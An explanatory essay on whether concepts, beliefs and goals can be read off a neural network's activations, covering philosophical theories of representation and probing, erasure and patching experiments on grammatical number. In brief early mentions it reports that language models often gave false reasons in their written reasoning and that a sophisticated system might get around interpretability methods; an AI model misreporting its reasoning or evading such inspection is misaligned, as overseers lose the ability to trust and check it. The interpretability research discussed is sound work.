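# Can concepts and goals be read off a neural network's internal states?

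## What would it mean to read a concept or a goal off a network?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another. It learns how to do this from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on very large neural networks. After a user asks a question, the network computes a great many intermediate numbers before it produces the first word of the answer, and anyone with the network's files can record all of them. Interpretability is the attempt to explain in human terms what a network is doing. Mechanistic interpretability studies the intermediate numbers and the computations that produce them, as well as the network's inputs and outputs. Some researchers hope to learn from the intermediate numbers what things a network represents, what it takes to be true of them, and what goals it has.

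People want to read concepts and goals off a network partly to predict what it will do. Tests of behaviour cover only the situations that somebody thought to test, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that such tests can confirm that a system has a capability but not that it lacks one. People also want a check on what a system says about itself. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) cites experiments in which language models wrote out their reasoning and often gave false reasons for their answers. Another motive is an old argument about whether a machine made only of adjustable connections could have thoughts at all. Researchers can inspect such a machine far more completely than they can inspect a brain, so Chalmers expects AI to be a good testing ground for theories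 of what mental states are about. He does not expect methods for reading a network to make AI safe by themselves, since a sophisticated system might find ways around them.

### Units, weights and activations

The smallest working part of a network is a unit, or neuron. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. With two inputs, its output is

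a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

where the w's are the weights, b is a constant and f is often the rule "replace anything negative by zero". Suppose the weights are 2 and −1 and b is 0. Inputs of 3 and 4 give 6 − 4 = 2, and the unit passes on 2. Inputs of 1 and 4 give −2, and the unit passes on 0. Units stand in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. The list of numbers that a layer computes for a given input is the activation at that layer.

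Training sets the weights. An algorithm runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the right one, and shifts every weight slightly to lower the error. After millions or billions of repetitions, the network does its task well, though nobody chose what any unit would respond to. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

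A language model is a network first trained to predict text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how probable each possible next token is given the preceding ones. Developers then train it further on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) warn against the "redescription fallacy" of inferring that a model can only predict tokens because its early training rewarded prediction. The training task shaped the model's internal mechanism, but we have to examine the network to find out what that mechanism is.

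### The residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, and the usual description of their internals comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model first converts each token into a fixed vector, or list of numbers, so "bank" starts with the same vector in a sentence about loans as in one about fishing. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position, and each later layer reads the stream and adds to it.

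A layer makes two kinds of addition. Its attention heads carry information from earlier positions to the present one, so that "water", "mud" and "fish" a few words back can shift "bank" towards the side of a river, in an example from Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. Its other part, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), consists of ordinary units and works on each position separately. If h₀ is the starting vector, and Aₖ and Mₖ are what the attention heads and the MLP of layer k add, then the stream after layer n is

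hₙ = h₀ + (A₁ + M₁) + (A₂ + M₂) + … + (Aₙ + Mₙ)

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

The stream is a running total and does no computing of its own. Whatever one layer adds stays there until another layer cancels it. The stream is a convenient place to look because nearly everything that one part of the model passes to another goes through it. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), which charts these connections for whole models, finds that attention heads pass information to one another across many layers. The stream is also crowded. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, but Elhage and colleagues calculate that the units in the first half of a 50-layer model outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred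 to one.

### An activation as a point, a concept as a direction

Just as two numbers give the position of a point on a sheet of paper, ten thousand numbers give the position of a point in a space of ten thousand dimensions. Nobody can picture that space, but the same arithmetic works in it. Every activation is a point in such a space, and inputs that the model treats alike tend to land near each other. A direction is a line through the space. To measure how far along it a point lies, we multiply each of the point's numbers by the matching number in the direction and add the results. For the direction (0.6, 0.8), the point (3, 4) scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and the point (4, −3) scores 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. Both points are equally far from the centre, but only (3, 4) lies along the direction.

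Suppose that, after training, one direction represents furriness, so that texts about cats produce activations far along it and texts about tax law do not. One activation can lie far along several directions at once. Beckmann and Queloz imagine a description of the Matterhorn that scores high for tallness, symmetry and pyramids. They add that a higher score need not mean more of the thing represented. A higher score for loudness may mean more loudness, but nothing can be more or less the Matterhorn, so that score is better taken as how prominent the mountain is in the text.

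In the residual stream, it would be arbitrary to go through the numbers one at a time and ask what each stands for, though this may seem more natural. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and get a model that behaves exactly as before with different numbers in every slot. A direction keeps its meaning because it rotates with the space, while the meaning of each slot changes.

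The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent concepts by directions. The strong version covers all concepts, and the weak version only some. Barez and colleagues review counterexamples to the strong version and regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds that such a claim has a definite meaning only once someone has specified the model, the place in the model, the definition of the feature and the data.

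"Feature" is the usual word for a direction or unit that responds to one describable thing. Barez and colleagues use "concept" for any distinct, reusable piece of information, including ones for which humans have no name. Philosophers usually use "concept" more narrowly, to mean a component of thoughts. Chalmers illustrates the difference with a feature that is active when a model flatters its user. A person can be a flatterer without having the concept of flattery, and likewise this feature may mark a habit of the model rather than something the model represents.

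### Concept, proposition, attitude

Suppose a researcher finds an earthquake direction in a model that helps run a city's emergency services, and later sees activations that lie far along it. The researcher has learned that the topic of earthquakes has come up, but not that an earthquake has happened. The topic would also have come up if the model were processing a denial that there had been an earthquake, the script of a drill, or a question about which bridges would survive an earthquake.

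The researcher does not yet have a proposition, which is something that can be true or false, such as *an earthquake has happened*. The concept *earthquake* by itself is neither true nor false. Philosophers commonly take propositions to be built out of concepts, and the same concepts can form very different propositions. In Chalmers's example, the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active whether a system represents *Kill humans* or *Don't kill humans*.

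We also need to know what attitude the system takes to the proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the standard form of a propositional attitude report as "S A that P", where S is a subject, A an attitude and P a proposition. One person may hope that P, another may fear it, and a third may suppose it for the sake of argument. An emergency system that believes there has been an earthquake should send ambulances, while one that gives it a probability of a tenth should perhaps check the seismometers. A system that has an earthquake as its goal is a danger to the city. Chalmers uses earthquakes and wars to contrast believing in an outcome with aiming at it. He draws the same contrast for fairness, where a system may believe that lenders often refuse loans to some group of people, or may have their refusal as its goal.

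Belief and desire differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. Someone who believes there has been an earthquake is mistaken if there has not been one, but someone who wants an earthquake is not mistaken in that way if none happens. So even a perfect account of what a state represents would not show whether the state is a belief or a desire. To find that out, a researcher would have to learn whether the rest of the system acts as if what the state represents is true or acts to make it true.

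Chalmers uses what he calls generalized propositional attitudes to talk about belief and desire without presupposing a mind. The category is broad enough to include a thermostat that registers 60 degrees and aims at 70. When researchers discuss a network's "goals" or its "model of the world", they can mean states in this broad sense and leave open whether anything in the network counts as a mind.

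### Active states and standing ones

Someone who is asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Philosophers call such a belief dispositional, because it is inactive but would come to mind on the right occasion. A state is occurrent when the thought is currently in mind. Chalmers applies the distinction to networks, placing occurrent states in the activations and dispositional ones in the weights. Beckmann and Queloz treat features in the same way, since a feature appears in the activations and the weights dispose the model to produce it.

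This limits what a recording can show. If a model's activations contain no trace of some goal while it processes recipes, the goal may be absent, or the recipes may not have activated it. Conversely, a state that is active now may be a passing effect of the prompt rather than a settled part of the system. Examining the weights does not give a complete list of attitudes either, because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or Tuesday, that it is raining or Wednesday, and so on without end. Chalmers accepts that a complete list is impossible for this reason, and suggests that his proposed running log of a system's attitudes might include only the active ones.

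### Four strengths of "read off"

A claim to have read something off a network can be weak or strong. A simple example from Millière and Buckner illustrates the differences. A model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" should give "are" a higher probability than "is", and to do so reliably it has to keep track of "keys" being plural, despite the singular "cabinet" in between.

The weakest claim is that the information can be extracted from the network's activations. For example, a researcher might train a small classifier, called a probe, on activations from many sentences to tell singular subjects from plural ones. If the probe also works on new sentences, the information is present in the activations. It might still have no effect on the network's output, just as an engine's noise carries information about its speed but doesn't turn the wheels.

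A stronger claim is that the network uses the information. To test this, a researcher has to change the activation and observe what happens. Millière and Buckner report that when experimenters erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations, the model got worse at matching verbs to subjects. This is good evidence that the model had been relying on that information.

A still stronger claim is that the state can be right or wrong about something. Suppose a state in a frog's brain is usually set off by flies but occasionally by bees. If the state represents whatever sets it off, then it represents *fly or bee* and is never mistaken. To say that the frog has mistaken a bee for a fly, we need a standard of correctness beyond the list of causes, and theories of representation differ over where that standard comes from. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language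 Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding made information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation the three tests for whether a language model represents a property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops misrepresentation from the list, and Chalmers regards it more as a requirement on theories of content than as a way to find out what a given state represents.

Finally, a reader might be able to find a state without knowing in advance what to look for, a quality Chalmers calls open-endedness. A probe for plural subjects lacks it, because the probe finds only plural subjects and needs examples with known answers. This limitation matters little for grammar but is serious for goals, since the goals that worry people most include ones that nobody thought to test for. Open-endedness is a property of the method rather than the state, so it doesn't always accompany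 the other qualities. A method may find thousands of unexpected features, none of which the network has been shown to use, while a narrow probe backed by a careful intervention may establish a great deal about a single feature.

### Who disagrees

Much of the disagreement over what such findings could show predates the networks. Classicists, following Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, hold that thinking requires symbols that combine by rules, much as words combine into sentences. Connectionists think that patterns of activity spread across many units can produce thought without such symbols. Representationalists hold that a belief is an internal state with the right content and role. The more cautious among them, such as Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, grant that language models have representations but doubt that these are stable enough to count as beliefs. Interpretationists, following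 Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, say that a system has a belief if attributing that belief to it makes good sense of its behaviour, whatever its internal structure. Fictionalists think it is useful to talk as if models had beliefs and goals, but no more than that. Sceptics think that even asking whether models have them is a category mistake, which comes from treating a text-producing machine as a person. Eliminativists, of whom Paul Churchland is the best known, expect a mature science to drop belief and desire from its account of human beings too.

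## When does an internal state represent something?

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. On a map, the vehicle is an inked line and the content is the road or coastline it stands for. In a neural network, the vehicle might be the activity of one unit or the position of an activation along some direction, and the content might be dogs, the grammatical plural, or a city. Researchers can identify a vehicle without knowing its content. For example, they may know exactly which direction in an image classifier responds to dogs, but not whether it represents dogs or fluffy things in general.

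Interpretability papers often use "feature" both for something inside the network and for the thing it represents. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* gives examples from two well-known papers. In 2020, Chris Olah and co-authors wrote that "features are connected by weights", which puts features inside the network, but they also wrote of "dog related features, including heads", which are parts of a dog. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and co-authors mostly used the word for things in a picture, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, but they also described features as directions in activation space. "Representation" is also ambiguous. Many machine-learning researchers apply it to any activation between input and output. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) contrasts this use with the philosophers' narrower sense. In that sense, a representation has a definite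 content, and a theory of content has to explain why a given state represents cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things.

### Information and use

According to Millière and Buckner, theories of content have converged on two conditions for a state to represent something. The information condition requires the state to correlate reliably with what it represents, as some neurons in the visual system fire when an edge at a certain angle comes into view. The use condition requires the state to guide later processing in a way that is appropriate to what it represents. If strengthening a state makes a model talk about cats, that is some evidence that the state represents cats.

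A state can carry information about something without representing it. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out that if carrying information were enough, a person's heart rate would represent excitement and green leaves would represent past sunshine. An edge-detecting neuron would represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a patch of texture all at once, because its firing correlates with all three.

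*The physics of representation* (Poldrack, 2020) describes a long dispute over what the fusiform face area represents. This patch of the human brain responds more strongly to faces than to other objects, but some researchers found that it also responds when bird-watchers look at birds and when car experts look at cars. It may therefore handle expert recognition of any kind, since nearly everyone is an expert on faces. Researchers can use statistical models to distinguish between such rival descriptions, but only those they have thought to include.

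A system can also contain information in a form it cannot use. The signals leaving the eye contain all the information the brain will get by sight about which object is in view. But a simple classifier cannot extract the object's identity from them until later stages of the visual system have rearranged them. Baker and colleagues compare this to an encrypted file, which represents its original contents only for someone with the key. They therefore distinguish between states that merely carry information, states that carry it in a usable form, and states that the system uses. They do not rank these notions of representation, since an engineer comparing two networks may need only the loosest one.

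Chalmers observes that information works well for perception but badly for abstract matters such as addition or democracy. Use handles those better, he notes, but often fails to determine which of several contents a state has. It is therefore natural to require both, but even then the frog's fly detector counts as representing *fly or bee*, a difficulty known as Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. Adding use doesn't rule out bees, because the detector's firing makes the frog shoot out its tongue in either case. A promising reply is that shooting out a tongue suits flies, which are food, but not bees, which sting. This reply, however, introduces a new idea, which is what the detector is for.

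### What the state is for

A smoke alarm that goes off at burnt toast has given a false alarm, not correctly detected "fire or toast", because people install smoke alarms to detect fires. A frog has no designer, so philosophers who want to say that its fly detector can also give false alarms take the detector's purpose from its history. On these theories, known as teleosemantics, a state represents what it has the function of responding to or being used for, and it misrepresents when something else sets it off.

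The main versions emphasize different parts of the history. Fred Dretske emphasized learning. An animal learns to use an internal state to control a movement because the state indicates a certain condition, and indicating that condition becomes the state's function. Ruth Millikan focuses on the parts of the animal that use the signal. The tongue strikes of ancestral frogs helped them survive only when they brought in food, so the signal means food. Karen Neander focuses on the part that produces the signal. That part evolved to respond to small, dark, moving things, so she takes those to be the content. On her account, a frog that snaps at a bee may have represented it correctly.

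Writers on AI most often borrow Nicholas Shea's version. For Shea, a behaviour succeeds when it produces the kind of outcome that helped establish or preserve that behaviour in the past. Natural selection can preserve a behaviour, as can learning from feedback or the behaviour's contribution to an individual organism's survival. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies this to the frog. It snaps at little black flying things, but the habit survived because those things tended to be flies, or nutritious, so the frog fails when it catches one that is neither. All these theories allow for error, but they disagree about which cases are errors. Biologists have known for decades which part of the frog's brain responds to moving dark spots and drives the strike, but what its states represent is still disputed.

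The best-known objection to all theories of this sort is Donald Davidson's Swampman, a perfect physical duplicate of a person, created by accident. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) explains that on a strictly evolutionary theory, none of Swampman's states is about anything, because it has the right internal organisation but no history. An analogous case for networks would be two identical files of weights, one produced by training and the other, by extraordinary chance, by a random number generator. Every measurement of the two files would give the same result, yet on a historical theory only the trained one has content.

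Some philosophers accept this result. Cameron Buckner has proposed that what a state represents depends on the system's future instead of its past. On his view, a state represents whatever it would come to indicate better as the system corrects its own errors. Swampman meets this condition as soon as it starts to learn. A language model whose weights no longer change is a harder case, unless the corrections it makes within a conversation count. Shea's theory is a less drastic response than either. It still appeals to history, but learning can fill the role of evolution, and trained networks have already done plenty of learning.

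Different kinds of training may therefore give a model different functions. Williams imagines that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków but the news has not yet spread. A model asked for the capital still answers "Warsaw". If it was trained only to predict text, the answer is a success, because "Warsaw" is still the most likely next word. If it was also trained on human ratings that favoured true answers, the same answer is a failure. On this view, the second model's function involves the world, while the first model's may involve only words. But the frog's problem also arises here, because raters reward answers that they believe. Training may have preserved a tendency to give answers that raters believe, which are usually but not always true.

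### Structural correspondence

A dot on a map stands for a town largely because of where it lies among the other dots. Theories of structural correspondence apply this idea to internal states. A set of states corresponds to a set of things if the two can be paired off so that relations among the states mirror relations among the things. In a rat's hippocampus, for example, each "place cell" fires most when the rat is in a particular spot, and cells for neighbouring spots tend to excite each other. The connections between cells thus mirror the layout of the rat's surroundings, and in several models of route-planning, the rat uses these connections to find a short way to a goal.

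Networks trained on text show correspondences too. Williams cites experiments by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues in which words for similar colours produced similar activations in three language models. The match with a standard chart of perceived colour was modest but statistically significant. This suggests but does not establish that the models represent colours.

The trouble is that correspondences are cheap, as the mathematician Max Newman argued in 1928 against Bertrand Russell. Take any hundred cities and any hundred units, and let f pair each city with a unit in any order at all. Then define a relation R among the units by the rule

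R(f(x), f(y)) holds exactly when city x lies within fifty miles of city y

The units now mirror the cities perfectly under R, but we have learned only that there are a hundred units. This works because any relation among the units was allowed to count. The usual remedy is to count only correspondences that the system uses.

Williams, following Shea, splits exploitation into two requirements. The first is that later processing must respond to the internal relation. Any differences in colour between neurons fail this requirement, even if they happen to mirror something in the world, because no process in the brain takes them as input. Some relations between activations meet it. Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick found that certain language models get from a country to its capital partly by adding a particular vector to the activation. When they took the vector from the Poland–Warsaw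 case and added it in the case of China, the model produced "Beijing". The addition had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, so this is at most part of the mechanism.

The other requirement is that the system succeeds because its internal states match this particular thing. Distances among the activity patterns in a frog's brain might by chance mirror distances among asteroids in another galaxy, but the patterns don't represent the asteroids, because that match doesn't help the frog catch flies. With language models, it is harder to tell which match explains the success. The way people use colour words mirrors the colours themselves, so a model that has learned only how the words are used will seem to have learned the colours.

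To separate the two, Williams suggests looking for cases where common word pairings don't match the facts. Text probably pairs "Australia" with "Sydney" more often than with the capital, Canberra, and "Nigeria" with "Lagos" more often than with the capital, Abuja. An experimenter could nudge the activations towards the true pattern of capitals or towards the pattern of common word pairs, and see which change helps the model more. What counts as helping depends on the model's task. The clearest published case of an exploited correspondence is a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, where the rules define the task.

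### Turning the conditions into tests

Harding showed how to test for representation in a language model without first choosing among theories of content. The framework divides the model at some layer. The part before the split turns a sentence into an activation, and the part after it turns that activation into an output. The vehicle of representation is the whole pattern of activations across many sentences, because a single activation is informative only relative to a way of decoding it.

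The test for information is whether a probe can predict a property Z of the sentence, such as the grammatical number of its subject, from the activation h. The information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z beforehand and H(Z | h) is what remains once h is known. If half the sentences have singular subjects, H(Z) is 1 bit. The average error of a probe, measured in bits on sentences it has not seen, can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty except by luck in the sample. So a probe with an average error of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least about 0.8 bits. A bad probe shows very little, since a better one might exist.

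The test for use is to remove the information and see whether the output gets worse. One way this test can go wrong is that the rest of the model may read the information differently from the probe, so removing what the probe reads leaves what the model uses intact. Harding therefore requires the removal to make every plausible, successful probe less certain. These probes stand in for the ways the rest of the model might read the activation.

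The intervention may also damage other information that the model represents. Suppose a model has to fill the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us", and after the intervention it no longer gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". The model may no longer represent which nouns are singular, or the intervention may have scrambled its analysis of the sentence, so that it no longer represents which noun is the subject. To rule out the second explanation, researchers should check that probes for all other properties give the same readings as before.

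Researchers can't check every probe for every property, so they train several and treat them as a sample. Harding accepts that representing something then becomes a matter of degree. Researchers also don't yet know which probes can plausibly stand in for the rest of the model.

Finally, researchers can test for misrepresentation. In Harding's example, a model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, possibly because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this explanation, the researcher changes the activation until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, leaving everything else unchanged. If the model then rates the sentence as more acceptable, the result supports the explanation.

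Millière and Buckner describe a similar procedure for a model that gives a singular subject a plural verb. They first check whether the probe classifies the activation as plural. If it does, they shift the activation to singular and see whether the verb changes to match. The first step is needed because the model can produce a plural verb even when the probe classifies the activation as singular. In that case, the fault is more likely in how the model used a correct state. Baker and colleagues call this misuse, and compare it to a person wearing prism glasses who reaches to one side of a cup even though their visual system still has good information about where it is.

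Millière and Buckner are right to treat their procedure as a diagnostic, to apply only after a theory has supplied a standard of correctness. Suppose an experimenter alters the frog's fly detector so that the frog no longer snaps at bees. If the detector is for finding flies, the change corrects a mistake, but if it is for finding food, and bees are edible, the change introduces one. The measurements are the same either way. This hardly matters for grammar, since everyone agrees on which subjects are singular, but it matters more in cases like that of Warsaw and Kraków. Harding lets the researcher stipulate the task, and with it what counts as a better output, while Williams would base that standard on the model's training history.

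### Twin Earth

If content depends on history, it depends on something outside the network's present state. Many philosophers think it also depends on surroundings, a view called externalism. Hilary Putnam argued for it in 1975 by imagining Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers is XYZ instead of H₂O. The word "water" refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, even when the two speakers are alike on the inside. By the same reasoning, identical language models trained on the two planets would have thoughts about different liquids, if they had thoughts at all, and nobody could discover this by inspecting their weights and activations.

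Chalmers offers three replies. A researcher can include facts about the environment among the facts used for interpretation, though it is not obvious how to specify them and some may be unknown. Or the researcher can settle for narrow content, the part of content that depends only on what is inside the system. A compromise is to use facts about the environment where they are available and otherwise use a description such as "the clear liquid around here".

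Narrow content seems to be enough to predict behaviour, since both models will produce the same advice for a thirsty user, to drink what comes out of the tap. But externalism rules out reading the full content of every state from the network's files alone.

### Is it only a manner of speaking?

A more radical objection is that networks do not represent anything, and that talk of representation is only a convenient way to describe arithmetic. This objection is stronger for networks than for brains, because we can already compute everything a network does without mentioning what its states might represent. Harding leaves room for the view that the only true explanations of a model describe either its arithmetic or its overall mapping from inputs to outputs.

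Chalmers grants that the arithmetic may predict everything, but replies that people could not follow it, and that it would not explain why the system acted as it did or capture generalisations. For example, if a model writes "are" after a thousand different plural subjects, a thousand lists of multiplications would predict each "are" but would not show what the cases have in common.

Poldrack goes further and argues that any system that behaves intelligently in the world must have internal states that reflect the world's structure. One example is a grey-scale photograph of a cat, 1,434 pixels by 1,076, with 256 possible shades for each pixel. There are 256 to the power of 1,542,984 possible pictures of that size, far more than there are atoms in the universe, so no system could learn to recognise cats by treating each picture separately. A system has to detect regularities such as edges and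 shapes. Poldrack concludes that the states of brains and artificial networks are representations in the philosophers' sense.

The argument makes it hard to regard a network's internal states as unstructured. But an objector can accept that the states are structured and useful and still deny that they are about anything. Calling a state a representation implies that it can be mistaken, which gives the two sides something to test. If researchers can repeatedly trace wrong outputs to wrong internal values, and correct the outputs by correcting those values, then describing the states as representations is more than a gloss, because it explains the errors.

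### More than one vehicle

The philosopher Fintan Mallory argues in *Representation in LLMs* that a transformer probably has several kinds of vehicle, just as a language has names that refer to objects, sentences that can be true, and other devices to mark a question or a command. Much of this debate assumes that a network has only one. Weights and activations are separate vehicles. Among the activations, some content may lie in directions, and some in the distances between activations at different word positions, which attention heads compute when they compare positions.

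Vehicles may also differ in format. Some ways of dividing text into tokens are purely nominal, like the numbers on footballers' shirts, where the system of labels has no meaningful relation to what the labels stand for. Other vehicles have an analogue format, in which their structure mirrors a structure in the world. Mallory calls this structural representation only if the network also computes with the relations that make up the structure. Attention heads do this, whereas older recurrent networks compress the preceding text into a single vector and have no operation for comparing one word's vector with another's. Mallory originally required a one-to-one match between vehicles and things, but dropped this requirement after Corey Maley criticized it, since two states may well stand for the same thing.

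If a network can represent a concept in the relation between two activations, a probe that reads one activation at a time could miss it. A failed search for a concept may therefore only mean that the researcher looked for the wrong kind of representation.

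## How do probes and interventions test for a concept?

The choice between "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" is a good test case for methods of reading a network. Grammatical number has only two values, nobody disputes the right answer, and the model's choice of verb shows whether it got the number right. Researchers have used this test since at least 2016, when Tal Linzen and colleagues collected a large set of suitable sentences from Wikipedia.

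### The linear probe

To train a probe for number, a researcher runs the model on many sentences, records the activation h at one layer and one word, and labels each recording "singular" or "plural". A linear probe turns h into a probability:

p(plural) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, and the sum of products w · h measures how far h lies along the direction w. The constant b moves the dividing line between singular and plural. The function σ maps the total, w · h + b, to a probability between 0 and 1, so a total of 0 gives 0.5 and a total of 2 gives 0.88. Training leaves the model's own weights unchanged and adjusts only w and b to minimise the average of −log(q), where q is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label.

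The researcher then tests the probe on sentences that were not in the training set. This test is needed because a probe with hundreds of weights can score well on its training sentences just by fitting chance patterns in them.

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, trained such probes on BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in a blank using the words on both sides. For visible nouns and verbs, the probes removed nearly all uncertainty about number at every layer. When the experimenters hid the verb, the activations at its position began with no information about number, since the blank looks the same in every sentence. By the middle layers, they had nearly all of it. So this information must travel from elsewhere in the sentence to the position where BERT chooses the verb.

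### Present in two places, used in one

Suppose a network represents the subject of a sentence with two numbers. Plural subjects give the activation (2, 1) and singular ones give (−2, −1). The next layer uses only the second number, and outputs "are" if it is positive and "is" if it is negative.

A probe with w = (1, 0) and b = 0 uses only the first number. It assigns plural subjects a 0.88 probability of being plural and singular ones 0.12, so it classifies every subject correctly. But if we set the first number to zero, the network picks the same verbs as before, because the next layer still receives 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones. If we instead flip the sign of the second number, the activation for a plural subject becomes (2, −1) and the network picks "is", while the probe still classifies the subject as plural. Both numbers carry information about whether the subject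 is plural, but the network uses only the second to choose the verb.

More recordings would not have helped, because the two numbers always rise and fall together. Probes with weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1) all classify every subject correctly, and ordinary training would give more weight to the unused number because it varies more. Lasri and colleagues call an encoding "functional" if the model relies on it and "spurious" if only a probe does. A researcher has to intervene to tell the two apart.

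### Control tasks

A high score can also come from what the probe itself has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which the word kept wherever it appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. For number, this would mean tossing a coin for each word, so that "keys" might count as singular in every sentence and "cabinet" as plural. The labels follow no rule of language, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. Selectivity is the gap between the two scores:

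selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, an earlier language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real labels and 71.2 on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of only 4.5, because it was much better at memorising the random labels. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units lowered its accuracy only to 97.2 and raised its selectivity to 16.6.

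The check also reversed the ranking of two ELMo layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make it easier to identify each word.

Critics agreed that probes need a baseline but objected to the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, whereas a control task always gives it the same label. The task therefore rewards memorising and doesn't resemble language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. Its own method, which prompts the model for the answer, got 74 per cent of the random labels right. That made it the least selective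 method in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, though another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. Activations usually make it easy to identify each word, so they may account for part of a score on random labels.

Researchers still use control tasks, and now design them around the specific shortcut they are concerned about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning to predict which activations would recover the right answer when inserted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. To test for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, so they were detecting more than position,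 though this doesn't show that the model uses what they detect.

### Erasing the information

In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, a way to test for use by erasing information. Lasri and colleagues applied it to number in BERT. They trained a linear probe with weights w, then removed from each activation whatever lay along w:

h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

In the made-up network, removing the direction w = (1, 0) turns (2, 1) into (0, 1). A new probe can still extract the subject's number from this vector, so the experimenter trains one and removes its direction too, which leaves (0, 0). The experimenter repeats these steps until no linear probe can extract the property.

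The drop in BERT's accuracy at choosing verbs closely tracked the loss of information about grammatical number in later layers, so BERT had evidently been using a linear encoding of number. It had separate encodings for nouns and verbs. Erasing the verب directions from a noun did no harm, nor did erasing the noun directions from the blank where the verb belonged. This also makes it unlikely that the procedure was just damaging the model generally.

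The same experiments helped to trace how information about number travels from the noun to the blank. Erasing number at the noun hurt performance only up to the eighth layer, while erasing it at the blank hurt only in the last few layers, so the transfer is over by about the eighth. When Lasri and colleagues stopped the blank from attending directly to the noun, accuracy fell by about 10 per cent. When they stopped every word from attending to the noun, it fell by up to 40 per cent. Much of the information evidently reaches the blank through other words.

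However, erasure alone shows only that something in the erased directions mattered, not which part. In the made-up network, erasing both numbers ruins the choice of verb, even though the network never used one of them.

Researchers have more recently intervened on narrower targets. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) studied Pythia-70M, a small research model. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a long learned list, and then changed one feature at a time. They measured the effect on 367 pairs of verb forms, because a feature that favours "is" over "are" may do so because of tense. Removing plural features from a plural noun made the model choose singular verbs. The corresponding singular features had less effect, which suggests that the model marks plurals and treats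 the singular as the default. Two larger models gave similar results. A linear probe would not have revealed this asymmetry, since it needs only one direction to separate the two classes.

Solinsky and Pakhomov also found a feature that strongly and consistently produced plural verbs when they turned it up, but that the model was not using for that purpose. After "The men that the dog bites", the next verb has to agree with "men", but the feature's strength normally depended on whether "dog", the noun inside the clause, was singular or plural. Relying on interventions alone can therefore mislead, because a state may change the output when an experimenter forces it to an unusual value and still play no part in how the model normally gets its answer. To avoid this mistake, they recommend checking that a feature takes clearly different values in the two kinds of sentence when nobody interferes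 with it.

### Activation patching and the Eiffel Tower

Activation patching copies part of an activation from one run of the model into another. In the made-up network, a singular subject gives (−2, −1). If we copy in the second number from a run with a plural subject, we get (−2, 1), and the verb changes from "is" to "are". With erasure, we can predict only that the model will do worse, but with patching we can predict a particular new answer, which accidental damage is much less likely to produce. However, this network never produces (−2, 1) by itself, and a real network's response to such a mixture may reveal little about what it does with ordinary activations.

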